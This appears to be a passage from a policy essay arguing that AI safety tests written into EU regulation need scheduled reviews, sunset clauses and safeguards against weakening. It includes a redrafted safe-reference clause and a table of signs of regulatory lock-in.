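Regular reviews depend on steady funding. An expert board used to review the recommended intake of vitamins and other nutrients about every five years. The US National Institutes of Health provided the board's core funding until 1995, and after that reviews went ahead only when the board could find sponsors. Its 2008 review of vitamin D and calcium had nine, including two Canadian agencies. A drafter should therefore assign the review to a named body with its own budget and set a deadline for its proposal.

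All five programmes that McCray and colleagues accepted separated the people who assessed the evidence from those who decided whether to change the rule. This makes it harder for officials to play down evidence against a rule they wrote. The separation is incomplete in the EU. *The Bathtub of European AI Governance* (Deckenbrunnen, Buscemi and colleagues, 2026) points out that the AI Office has no legal autonomy from the Commission, although it both enforces rules and helps develop standards.

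The Act's scientific panel of independent experts could take on the first task by reporting every six months on which tests had stopped working and what could replace them. The AI Office would have to respond publicly. The panel would need paid staff and access to evaluation results, because companies produce most of the evidence.

A body whose job is to propose replacements may propose too many, so it should also have to estimate the cost of each change and be free to recommend keeping the current test. McCray and colleagues also see scheduled reviews as a way to encourage research. Scientists and funders have little reason to study a question that officials have closed for good, but they will invest in better tests if they know when somebody will need them.

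### Justify each test again before it enters a standard

Regulators should not write a test into a formal standard just because companies already use it. They often don't revisit rules they adopted in a hurry. GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* (2012) found that American agencies had issued about 35 per cent of major rules between 2003 and 2010 without first publishing a proposal for comment. GAO examined 123 of these rules closely. The agencies had asked for comments afterwards on 77, but they neither replied nor issued a follow-up rule for 26 of those. One of the 26 had drawn 4,627 comments. When agencies did respond, they often improved the rule.

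A later study, GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* (2026), covered 116 major interim rules issued without a prior proposal between January 2013 and January 2025. Agencies issued no final rule for 64 of them (55 per cent). Some may not have needed one, since 30 of the 116 set up emergency loans during the pandemic. But even if all 30 were among the 64, agencies would still have left 34 of the other 86 (about 40 per cent) without a final rule. Agencies did finalise the remaining 52 rules, and for 49 of those they documented how they had considered the comments. Requiring a second decision therefore seems to make agencies look at the evidence, or at least document that they did.

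The first European standard for high-risk AI took about 41 months from request to citation. If a committee chose a test for frontier models at the start of a process that long, the test would already be outdated when it took effect unless it stayed useful for more than 41 months.

A drafter could require anyone who wants a test in the standard to show, within six months of publication, that it still distinguishes dangerous models from safer ones. If nobody can show this, the standard would keep the general requirement and leave the test out. This extra step could delay standards that are already late, but leaving the test out by default limits the delay because the committee can publish without it.

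### One clause redrafted

The EU code's rule on safe reference models shows how these choices fit together. In condensed form, the part that covers older models allows the following:

> A developer may treat a model as a safe reference if the model was on the market before 10 July 2025, the developer knows enough about it, and there are no reasonable grounds to believe that its risks are unacceptable.

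A version that can be revised might read:

> 1. A safe reference allows a developer to show, with less testing, that a later model poses no greater risk.
> 2. A model may be a safe reference for a given risk for 12 months after its developer completes the full assessment of that risk under this code.
> 3. A developer may rely on other evidence if it shows that this evidence would reveal an increase in the risk at least as reliably.
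> 4. A model loses its safe reference status early if the comparison tests can no longer distinguish it from more capable models, or if a serious incident casts doubt on its safety.
> 5. Until 2 August 2027, a model released before 10 July 2025 may be a safe reference without the assessment in paragraph 2.
> 6. Every 12 months, the AI Office publishes a decision, based on a report by the scientific panel, on whether to change the period in paragraph 2.

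Paragraph 5 is a sunset clause that closes the old route on the date by which models of that age have to comply with the AI Act anyway. Developers then return to the ordinary evaluation, so no duty disappears. Paragraph 6 is a review clause, and the 12-month period stays in force if the AI Office misses the date.

The new version would cost more for developers that release only small variants of an old model, because they would have to repeat the old model's full assessment or test each variant properly. If a full assessment cost €1 million and the exemption saved €300,000 per variant, repeating the assessment would save money only if the developer released at least four variants a year. A developer that releases a new top model every year already has to assess it fully, so it would get a fresh reference at no extra cost.

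### The dangers of easy revision

A rule that is easy to improve is also easy to weaken. Congressional Research Service's *Ozone and Particulate Matter Air Standards* reports that in 2018 the EPA announced it would speed up its air quality reviews and at the same time disbanded a panel of scientists that had advised staff on a particular pollutant. John Bachmann, a former EPA official, questioned in E&E News' *Pruitt goal for reg reviews a bridge too far for EPA* whether the administration cared as much about the law as about finishing before the end of the president's term. In 2026 the EPA was asking a court to strike down its own 2024 limit on fine particles, which would restore the looser 2012 limit.

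Lobbying could produce similar reversals in an AI code. The best safeguard is to require more evidence to weaken a test than to strengthen one. The regulator could drop or relax a test only after the independent panel had published its view and the results of both versions on the same models. Relaxing a test should still be possible, since some tests will turn out to be pointless.

Frequent changes also make it hard to compare models over time. If a 2026 model scores 60 on the old test and a 2027 model scores 45 on a new one, the scores don't show which is more dangerous. Evaluators can solve this by running both tests on a few models before the old test expires. If the 2026 model scores 30 on the new test, the 2027 model is probably more capable. The extra testing costs money, but only for those few models.

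Each change burdens small companies more. A switch that costs €2 million takes 10 per cent of the annual revenue of a company that earns €20 million, but only 0.01 per cent for one that earns €20 billion. Deckenbrunnen and colleagues also cite surveys in which uncertainty about the AI Act made companies hesitate to invest. The regulator can help by supplying free test software, grouping changes on one fixed date a year and giving small companies longer to switch. It should not exempt them altogether, because a dangerous model is just as dangerous when a small company makes it.

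The last danger is that a sunset date passes before a replacement is ready, leaving a gap. Congress let a ban on certain assault weapons lapse after ten years, despite proposals to make it permanent. It avoided a gap in the Patriot Act, the surveillance law passed after the attacks of 2001, by extending expiring provisions for three months before renewing most of them in March 2006.

*After the sunset* shows that temporary laws can keep influencing behaviour after they expire, so some developers would probably keep running a lapsed test. But the careless ones might stop first. A drafter can prevent a gap with a single six-month extension that keeps the old test as a minimum, while the general duty to use state-of-the-art methods stays in force. A renewable extension could make the stopgap permanent.

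### Signs of lock-in that an outsider can look for

Researchers, journalists and smaller governments will rarely see a company's full test results, but they can look for other signs of lock-in. Each sign could have an innocent explanation, so finding one is a reason to apply the three-part test but does not prove lock-in.

| Sign | Where to look | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| A review date passes with no published decision | The regulator's website | A short delay |
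| Several reviews in a row keep the test and cite no new research | Review decisions | The test still works |
| Nearly every new model passes | Published model reports | Models have become safer |
| Developers' research papers use a newer test than their compliance reports | Papers and report summaries | The newer test is not yet reliable |
| An incident occurs that the test should have predicted, and the test stays the same | Incident reports and the annex | The company ran the test badly |
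| Nobody has the job or budget to propose a replacement | Budgets and job advertisements | An outside institute is doing the work |
| A draft standard copies the test without new evidence | Public enquiry on the draft | The committee has evidence it cannot publish |

A regulator can make several of these signs easier to see, without revealing any test questions, by publishing a yearly list of the tests companies used, how many companies used each one, and when a company first used it. If the list showed that eight of ten developers still relied on a test from three years earlier, anyone could ask the regulator why.
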